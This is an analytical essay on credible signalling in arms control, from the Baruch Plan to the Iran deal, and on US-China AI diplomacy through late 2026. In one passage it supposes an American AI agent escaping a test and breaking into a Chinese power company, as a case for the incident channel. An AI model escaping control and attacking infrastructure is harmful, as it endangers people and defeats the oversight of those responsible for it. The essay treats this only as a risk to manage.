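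American overconfidence made a better offer less likely. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, usually said the Soviet Union would need 20 years to catch up. Two senior science officials had estimated three or four years, but secrecy rules kept them from challenging Groves effectively. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. If American leaders had expected to lose their monopoly so soon, they would have had more reason to trade it away while it was still worth something. Stimson had argued in his 1945 *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* that making sure the Soviet Union would be a willing partner when it got the bomb mattered more than whether that took four years or 20.

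Zaidi and Dafoe are somewhat encouraged that the plan got as far as it did. Within a year of Hiroshima, a proposal that would normally have seemed absurd was official American policy. But support for it was fragile, and a Soviet spy scandal in February 1946 quickly weakened it. Domestic politics also shaped the offer. Truman chose Baruch largely because Congress and conservatives would accept him, and Baruch appointed advisers who knew little about atomic energy.

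The review *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites Boudreaux and colleagues for the lesson that rivals are unlikely to think a plan is fair if it locks in one country's technological advantage. Zaidi and Dafoe add that the two powers would have found a symmetrical deal more easily if they had been equal in both atomic and conventional forces.

### Reagan's offer to share missile defences

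Forty years later, the United States again led in a technology that frightened Soviet leaders. In 1983 President Reagan had started the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme on shooting down nuclear missiles, partly from space. Soviet leaders feared that the United States could strike first and then use its defences to stop any surviving Soviet missiles.

In January 1986, Gorbachev proposed abolishing nuclear weapons by 2000. Many American officials dismissed this as propaganda, but Reagan welcomed it, according to the National Security Archive's *Soviet nuclear abolition proposal in January 1986 welcomed by Reagan* (2016). The two leaders met in Reykjavik that October.

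According to the American notes of their second session, in the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Reagan said he would immediately sign a treaty committing the United States to share the benefits of missile defence, provided that both countries also eliminated their ballistic missiles. He argued that neither side could then combine a surprise attack with a shield, and that the defences would protect both countries only against cheating or a third country's missiles.

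Gorbachev replied that he could not take the offer seriously. The United States would not sell the Soviet Union oil-drilling equipment, automatic machinery or even milk factories, so he did not expect it to hand over its most advanced military technology. He said that would take "a second American Revolution". Reagan said he would give up the project if he thought others would not receive the benefits. Gorbachev answered that he did not think Reagan knew what the project contained.

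This was a strong objection even if Reagan was sincere. The defences did not exist yet, and Reagan would leave office in January 1989, so a later president would have to deliver them, probably against the wishes of the armed forces and Congress. Washington could have made the promise somewhat more believable by selling the milk factories first. The sale would have proved little about weapons, but refusing even that made the promise to share missile defences sound absurd.

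Reagan tried to reassure Gorbachev by saying that after the war the United States had offered to put its nuclear weapons under international control when it "could have dictated to the whole world". Gorbachev moved on to his next question. Reagan remembered this offer, the Baruch Plan, as proof of American restraint, but Molotov had condemned it in 1946 as a way to keep the American nuclear monopoly.

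The talks collapsed the next day over where the United States could test its missile defences. Gorbachev wanted both countries to stay in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty for ten years and keep work on space defences inside laboratories. The final American text, in the National Security Archive's *Transcript of Gorbachev-Reagan Reykjavik Talks* (1986), would also have kept both countries in the treaty for ten years, but it allowed any research, development and testing that the treaty permitted. The two governments disagreed about what the treaty permitted. Reagan wrote in his diary that "the price was high but I wouldn't sell", according to Klein's account for the History website.

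Gorbachev may not have feared the defences themselves very much. He told Reagan that SDI was not a military concern at present and that the Soviet Union would respond in a different way. Savranskaya and Blanton (2006) report in *The Reykjavik File* that his scientists had told him decoys and extra warheads could defeat it cheaply. But Gorbachev too had to win consent at home. He said his difficulty was explaining to his people and allies why they should cut their missiles while the treaty limiting defences collapsed.

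Savranskaya and Blanton ask what would have happened if Gorbachev had accepted the offer to share. Washington would then have been under pressure to deliver, and public enthusiasm might have helped overcome military resistance. This is speculative, but it suggests that a government can usefully respond to a doubtful offer by accepting it in principle and making each of its own concessions depend on a matching delivery by the other side. It would then lose little if the promise proved false.

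By 30 October the Soviet leadership was ready to allow tests in the air and on the ground, though not in space. The same offer might have rescued the talks if it had come a few weeks earlier. But by late October the Iran-Contra scandal, over secret American arms sales to Iran, was about to weaken Reagan, and his military chiefs were warning that a world without ballistic missiles would require far more spending on conventional forces.

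### Inspectors and tanks

At Reykjavik Gorbachev also said that, once the two sides got down to details, the Soviet Union would want verification three times more than the Americans did. Stalin and most of his successors had opposed letting foreign inspectors into the country. A month before the summit, Soviet negotiators in Stockholm had agreed to let foreigners inspect military exercises on Soviet soil, but few people in Washington expected the Soviet Union to open its missile bases.

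In February 1987 Gorbachev stopped insisting that a deal on intermediate-range missiles must also limit SDI. He and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty that December. It banned all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of these missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet. Each country's inspectors watched the other destroy its missiles. American inspectors also kept a permanent post outside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors kept one outside a plant in Utah.

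Admitting inspectors was a credible signal, because a government that planned to cheat would have lost far more by doing so. The United States had demanded the right to inspect almost anywhere. When the Soviet Union began to agree, American officials worried about Soviet inspectors in their own factories and intelligence sites, and reduced their demands. Coe and Vaynman's dilemma had therefore affected the United States too, although it was the more open of the two countries.

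The treaty covered only a small part of each arsenal, and the Soviet Union could still hit every European city with other missiles. It was good evidence that Moscow would obey this treaty, but weaker evidence that Moscow no longer threatened Western Europe.

The troop cuts addressed that fear more directly. On 7 December 1988 Gorbachev told the United Nations that he would reduce the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 men, about a tenth of the total, without asking for anything in return. The plan included withdrawing six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary, along with assault troops and equipment for crossing rivers. These cuts were harder to dismiss than the larger ones of 1956, because they removed forces the Soviet Union would have needed for a surprise attack on Western Europe.

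Reagan changed his mind about the Soviet Union fairly early. When a reporter in Moscow asked him in the spring of 1988 whether he still thought it was an "evil empire", he said he had been talking about "another time, another era". *Geneva to Moscow*, a history of the summits, reports that Gorbachev had privately urged him in March to say something similar. The remark was therefore partly a favour to Gorbachev, but Reagan would be unlikely to have agreed to it five years earlier.

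His successor's advisers took longer. In January 1989, weeks after the UN speech, President Bush's national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, said the Cold War was not over and suggested that Gorbachev might be trying to divide the Western alliance. The new administration spent months reviewing its policy. Most of the remaining doubt lasted until that autumn, when Gorbachev let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall without sending in troops.

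Most of the sceptics in Washington were therefore not convinced until about two years after the INF Treaty, and nearly four years after Gorbachev's first abolition proposal. This fits Kydd's account of building trust in steps, but the pace is discouraging for AI, where two years is more than three times the present American lead.

Gorbachev's cuts left the Soviet Union with fewer tanks in Germany and so less able to attack, whatever his motives. Western governments could therefore feel safer before they had settled why he was cutting his forces. Some Western hawks argued that he was doing so only because the Soviet economy could no longer support them, and economic trouble was certainly part of the reason.

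### The Iran deal and the next president

The nuclear deal with Iran shows that inspection and compliance may not save an agreement. In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to strict limits on its nuclear programme. It removed about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and shipped nearly all its enriched uranium abroad. American officials estimated that Iran would then need about a year to make enough material for one bomb, instead of two or three months. In January 2016, after international inspectors confirmed these steps, the other countries lifted many of their sanctions.

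The American government had feared a secret Iranian bomb. Iran feared that sanctions would return after it had given up its bargaining power. In March 2015, 47 Republican senators warned Iran's leaders in a letter that the next president could revoke such an agreement "with the stroke of a pen".

President Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018. He objected that important limits would expire and that the deal did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups in the region. Inspectors had repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to its nuclear limits. Britain, France and Germany tried to preserve the deal, but many of their companies left Iran to avoid American penalties. Iran mostly kept to the limits for another year, then exceeded them in stages. By April 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 percent, a short technical step from weapons grade.

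This was a type shift caused by an election. The deal also lacked an automatic penalty for the United States if it left, whereas UN sanctions could return automatically if Iran cheated, and did return in September 2025. Iran could only threaten to resume its nuclear work, which did not deter Trump. Acting on that threat exposed Iran to attack, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites.

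Senate approval would have made the deal harder to abandon, but perhaps not by much. President George W. Bush withdrew the United States from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and President Trump withdrew from the INF Treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of breaking it, although the Senate had approved both. A Chinese negotiator who studied this record would want concessions that an American president could not easily reverse.

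### What made some offers believable

| Offer | What the other side had to take on trust | What it could see before relying on the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | That America would give up its bombs after the Soviet Union had revealed its uranium | No American disarmament |
| Sharing missile defences, 1986 | That a later president would hand over advanced technology | Continued bans on selling much simpler technology |
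| INF Treaty, 1987 | That neither side had hidden missiles | Destruction of missiles in front of inspectors |
| Soviet troop cuts, 1988 | That the troops would not return | Tanks leaving Eastern Europe |
| Iran deal, 2015 | That later presidents would not bring back sanctions | Relief from many sanctions in 2016 |

The offers that changed minds involved sacrifices that the other side could see and that would take time to reverse. Sanctions relief was also visible, but a president could cancel it with a signature. Personal trust does not explain the pattern well, since Reagan and Gorbachev failed to reach an agreement in October 1986 but signed a treaty 14 months later.

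In 1946 and 1986 the United States, which had the technological lead, promised to give something up later. The more convincing concessions came in 1987 and 1988 from the Soviet Union, which was in economic trouble and already struggling to afford its weapons. A leader in AI would be in the American position of 1946, with much to lose by going first. These cases therefore show what a believable offer looks like, but they give less reason to expect a confident leader to make one.

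AI would make such offers harder in other ways. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that governments controlled and paid for early nuclear technology, while private companies build most AI and will continue to. AI is already valuable throughout the economy, and its dangers are harder to picture than a destroyed city. A country gains little from more nuclear weapons once it can reliably retaliate after an attack, but there may be no similar point at which more AI stops being useful.

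Some differences between then and now could help cooperation. In 2021 Zaidi and Dafoe thought today's great powers knew more about each other than the United States and the Soviet Union had, and that their interests conflicted less. The first point still seems right, but the second looks more doubtful now that so many American policymakers describe the AI race as zero-sum.

This kind of signal is hardest to send with software. A country that destroys a missile must spend time and money to build another, but one that deletes an AI model in front of inspectors may have kept a copy. The nearest equivalent to withdrawing tanks from East Germany would be destroying a large number of AI chips, or moving them abroad, where a rival could watch. Private companies own most of the AI chips in the United States, so a president who wanted to make this offer would first have to persuade or compel them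 to give up the chips.

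## What the United States and China have offered each other on AI

Since 2024, the United States and China have mostly exchanged statements that people should stay in control of AI, along with a promise to warn each other about accidents. Over the same period, each has given the other reasons to doubt those statements. Neither has destroyed AI chips in front of the other's inspectors or moved any abroad as a guarantee.

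### From Lima to Washington

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that humans, not AI, must make any decision to use nuclear weapons. In *The Window Before the Workarounds* (China Focus, 2026), the student Charlie Andrade calls the statement brief and non-binding but treats it as a starting point for limits on AI. The agreement required little of either government, since neither had shown any wish to give AI that decision. Neither can check whether the other is complying without access to the other's nuclear command systems.

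Trade was the priority when President Trump met Xi in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), China promised to "effectively eliminate" its export controls on rare earths, metals needed for electronics and weapons. It also promised to end its retaliation against American chipmakers. China's Commerce Ministry described the first promise more narrowly, as a one-year suspension of controls it had announced that month.

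Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, and the two leaders agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability" based on "fairness and reciprocity", in the words of the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). In Cold War arms control, strategic stability meant that neither superpower could gain by striking first. In this agreement the term describes good relations in general, so either government could claim to be honouring the agreement whatever it did about AI.

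According to *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the two countries set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI at their Washington summit of 23 to 25 September, with the next exchange due in November. They also agreed to open a channel for communicating about AI incidents, and their armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

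It was unclear which incidents would justify using the incident channel or what each side would tell the other, Berkowitz wrote in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Some people compare the channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, has suggested that the talks cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

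The two governments use different names for the dialogue. The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said both leaders had agreed to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Trump thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. China's text still says "AI", and its foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", as Mint reported. Trump uses the new term for all AI, so the name does not mean that the governments have agreed to discuss superintelligence in the usual sense.

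The two countries have held at least one session of the dialogue. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes China's Commerce Ministry as saying that officials held the first session during trade talks in the United States, shortly before the summit. American and Chinese officials had already discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, under Biden. Combining trade and AI gives negotiators more to exchange, since Washington could offer lower tariffs in return for a concession on AI. But a dispute over soybeans could also interrupt talks about AI accidents. The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.

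On 10 November Bessent told an audience in New York that he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also wanted to prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems", and warned that the two sides should have no illusions about their differences. This was the most specific American offer so far. Shared tests would give the two governments a common way to describe what a dangerous model can do, which they would need before they could agree to limit one.

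### What Shenzhen produced

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Xi urged the two countries to guard against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control, according to the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship as a whole, but the account mentions no new agreement on AI.

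The next day, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

The agreement would go well beyond the one on nuclear weapons, but its scope is uncertain. Bessent first spoke of "any military decisions" and later of any "major military operation". The first wording would require a person to take part whenever an armed drone chose a target, while under the second a commander could approve an attack and let machines choose every target. The word "involved" is also vague, because an officer who approves hundreds of computer-generated targets an hour is involved in each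 decision but has little control over it.

BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a wider agreement on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. Xinhua's account mentions no such agreement, so this may be a loose description of what Trump said about the talks. It is also unclear whether the exchange promised for November took place. The Korea Times had understood the date to mean the leaders' own meeting. If that is right, the exchange may have been only a few minutes of their hour in Shenzhen.

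The presidents also joined Vladimir Putin in declaring that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They agreed that their three countries would discuss how to reduce nuclear risks. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) added that China's arsenal was still far too small for three-way negotiations to be fair or realistic. Beijing could make the same objection to limits on computing power, because American labs have far more of it.

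### What the promises are worth

Almost all of these steps are cheap talk. The next table asks how one side could discover that the other had broken its word.

| Step | What would reveal a breach | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear weapons, November 2024 | Access to nuclear command systems | Cheap talk |
| Rare-earth supplies, October 2025 | Missing shipments | Verifiable commitment, but about trade |
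| "Strategic stability", May 2026 | Nothing specific | Cheap talk |
| AI dialogue, September 2026 | A cancelled meeting | Verifiable, but attending costs almost nothing |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | An accident that one side hid and the other discovered | Cheap talk until someone uses it |
| Exchange of testing methods, November 2026 | Little, since neither side knows what the other has kept back | Cheap talk so far, and a modest costly signal if the methods are good |
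| Humans in military decisions, November 2026 | Access to military systems | Cheap talk |

Cheap talk can help the two governments coordinate if they are in an assurance game, but it would achieve nothing in a prisoner's dilemma. We would expect to hear Xi's call for human control and Bessent's announcement in either game, so they don't show which one the governments are in.

The incident channel could become more valuable than the rest. Suppose an American AI agent escapes from a test and breaks into a Chinese power company. Beijing thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the intrusion is an accident and a 70 percent chance that it is an attack. Washington calls to say it was an accident. If Washington would always call after an accident, but would also make the same call after half of its attacks, Beijing should raise its estimate of the chance of an accident only to 46 percent.

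Now suppose Washington also gives China what it needs to find the agent and shut it down. A government that was attacking would rarely do that. To use invented numbers, if an attacker would do so only 5 percent of the time, the chance of an accident rises to 90 percent. An attacker could easily make the call, but it would be more reluctant to share the technical details, because they would also show China how the American system works and how it failed. The two governments would therefore do well to agree now on what a warning must contain, since neither will want to decide that during an emergency.

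Governments can also report only the accidents they know about. Private companies run most of the systems that might escape, and a company may take weeks to notice or admit an accident. If Beijing came to expect a call after every accident, it might take the lack of a call as proof of an attack.

### Chips, copying and rare earths

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its export controls to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. The rule requires a licence to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States. According to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, it took effect on the day the two presidents met. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures.

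The rule is a costly signal, since American chipmakers lose sales, but it signals that Washington will accept those losses to stay ahead. That fits what American officials say. Bessent called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" in AI (Seth, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, 2026). Before the September summit, he warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the race (Gonzalez, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*, 2026). Bessent is also the main American sponsor of the AI dialogue, so Chinese officials hear him both support talks and warn against China winning.

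Trump has been more lenient on chips than some of his officials wanted. Head Topics cites American press reports that he put off tougher limits. On the day of the new rule, he told reporters he didn't think "you want to insult China just before you get there". He has suggested that China might be able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once better ones exist. For now, the best chip China can buy under licence is the older H200.

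China has ordered few H200s, which Bessent attributes to the country's effort to build its own chips. Beijing may also be wary of depending on a supply that a later US president could cut off. Offers to sell chips may therefore earn Washington little goodwill, even when Chinese laboratories badly need computing power.

American policy has also changed quickly under a single president. *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* (Werbach, November 2025) described an administration keen to spread American AI hardware around the world, even if Chinese firms used it. A year later Trump said at a press conference that he would not allow American companies to build data centres overseas. This is hard to reconcile with the new rule's exemption for American companies, so it may never become policy. If it did, Washington could hardly place chips abroad as a guarantee of restraint.

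American officials and companies have complaints of their own. American companies accuse Chinese laboratories of copying their models through distillation, as OpenAI accused DeepSeek of doing in January 2025. Many also refuse to serve customers in China. Distillation lets Chinese developers gain from American research without Washington's consent, so American officials may conclude that any slowdown at home would help China catch up. Bessent also says that hackers are using "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks and that an American lead is the best defence.

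Rare earths are China's main counterpart to chips. China controls roughly 70 percent of the global supply, according to Andrade. The Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls for more balanced US-China trade ties* (2026) reported that in November 2026, a year after Busan, the American trade representative was still urging Beijing to "fully implement its past commitments" on rare earths. On the same call, Chinese officials complained about American trade restrictions. The two governments still disagree about whether China has done enough, even though buyers know whether their metals have arrived. This is discouraging for agreements on AI, because the Busan promise was the easiest of all to verify.

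Trump's remarks probably worry Beijing at least as much as the export controls. In July he said that whoever wins the AI race "is probably going to win, period" (Greminger, *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*, 2026). In September, after agreeing to the incident channel, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. The day after meeting Xi in Shenzhen, he said that the United States was ahead, China was second, and "Whoever wins SI wins". Global Times printed that last remark, and its readers could naturally conclude that an American president who won the race would use the victory.

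In the same press conference, Trump said the two countries could work together on safeguards. This is not a contradiction if he means safeguards that do not affect who wins, and everything the two countries have agreed to so far fits that description.

Trump opened the Shenzhen meeting by telling Xi that "as long as you and I are in charge", they would never have a problem, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. This offers a Chinese planner little reassurance, because Trump's term ends in January 2029. If powerful AI arrives after that, another president will decide how to use it.

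### What Beijing wants

China's official position is that people must keep control of AI, the two powers should manage its risks on equal terms, and the United Nations should have the central role in governing it. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, called the dialogue with Washington an "important pathway" and based it on "respect, fairness and reciprocity". In its account of the May summit, the White House had mentioned only fairness and reciprocity, but by September it had added respect, a small symbolic concession.

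In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China wants to base in Shanghai. It would give poorer countries a say they would not have in a bargain between two powers, and would give China influence over the rules. Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Bilateral talks are therefore the only forum that both governments accept for now.

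The Chinese accounts of the Washington and Shenzhen summits don't suggest any offer to slow down. Xi has urged China to "take the lead and win advantages" in AI, and a national plan from 2025 calls the technology "a powerful engine of economic development". When Xi says that AI must stay under human control, he is asking for safe development, which a government can promise without giving up any computing power. American negotiators would overinterpret the phrase if they took it as support for a pause.

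Chinese leaders' beliefs about superintelligence are harder to establish. Werbach writes that artificial general intelligence matters less to China's leading developers than to American ones, and that Beijing treats AI as a means to other goals. Delaney also finds that influential Chinese people are more sceptical about where language models will lead. But Alibaba's chief executive has announced a plan to build superintelligence, and on 16 July 2026 Xi called for measures to prevent AI risks. We cannot tell from public speeches whether Xi was thinking of chatbots, weapons or something that could escape human control.

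China's leaders might accept different terms depending on whether they believe in superintelligence. Sceptics would lose little by agreeing not to build it, but would see little reason to let in inspectors. Believers might be more willing to sign a limit, or more inclined to race.

### Whether talks could lead to limits

The hope that rules on AI could work rests on the small number of organisations involved. Andrade counts about two dozen across the two countries with the chips and models to work at the frontier, and most depend on their governments in some way. Washington's attempt to reduce trade with China through tariffs involved tens of thousands of exporters. China's share of direct American imports fell by eight percentage points between 2017 and 2024, but total imports kept rising as companies bought from Vietnam, Mexico and Taiwan instead. Andrade argues that rules on AI could still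 work because companies have not yet had time to find similar ways around them.

He suggests starting with common tests and three red lines: no AI should improve itself without human approval, help design weapons of mass destruction, or carry out cyberattacks on its own. The two countries seem able to agree on a statement of the first two. It may already be too late for the third, since a Chinese model that anyone can download has built working attacks on a web browser without human help.

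Werbach, who teaches at the University of Pennsylvania, also expected common ground on testing, a year before Bessent proposed it. But he points out that many of the most dangerous uses of AI are valuable to armies and spies. A model that can find unknown software flaws for a terrorist could also find them for an intelligence agency, and neither government is likely to give up that ability. The talks could therefore make progress on accidents and terrorism but do little to limit military AI.

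Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, welcomes the Shenzhen understanding but wants clear limits on which decisions must stay in human hands. He says the Chinese army wants AI because it speeds up decisions. A strict promise to keep a person involved would slow both armies down, and neither could see whether the other was keeping it. Liao adds that nobody has yet worked out scenarios in which an AI error starts or prolongs a war. Officials from both countries could do that together without revealing secrets.

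The Chinese analysts' views come from Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, so they show what Beijing is willing to print. Cui Fan, a trade economist, thinks Washington wants the two countries to manage risks jointly while it keeps its technological advantage. This fairly summarizes what Bessent says in public. China can accept such an arrangement for accident warnings, which help both sides equally, but it has much less reason to accept a limit on training that would keep it in second place.

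Two others were more concerned with whether existing promises would be kept. In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Wu Xinbo of Fudan University says officials should put the leaders' understandings into practice. He Weiwen, of the Center for China and Globalization, wants the United States to take concrete steps to undo the damage from measures such as the new chip rule. American officials similarly want China to act on its promises on rare earths, so each side is waiting for the other to act first.

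George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group in Washington, thinks the governments may begin with something easy, such as farm trade, because early results can build trust. But little of that trust would carry over to AI. China buys soybeans partly because it needs them, and it would buy them even if it meant to break an AI agreement, so in Kydd's model the purchase would not be evidence that it intended to keep one.

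Greminger, a Swiss diplomat, replies to sceptics that rivals need only a shared fear to cooperate, and cites agreements on the ozone layer and nuclear proliferation. The ozone case is a weak parallel because nobody expected refrigerator gases to provide a military advantage. His point that the bar for cooperation can be low at first is better. The September agreement met that bar even though both governments were still trying to win.

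The talks seem likely to produce more meetings, some shared testing methods and perhaps a working channel for communicating about incidents. These would be worth having even if the talks achieved nothing more. Limiting the most powerful models would require at least one government to decide that winning is less important than it now says, and neither has publicly shown any sign of doing so.

The next opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, the fourth meeting between Trump and Xi in 2026. Trump says Xi will attend, according to Argumenty i Fakty's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). The two sides still have to settle their tariff cuts and decide what happens when the truce runs out, which could easily take up the whole meeting. If they do discuss AI, the simplest way to improve on Shenzhen would be to publish a single text, in both languages,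 of what they agreed there about humans and military decisions.
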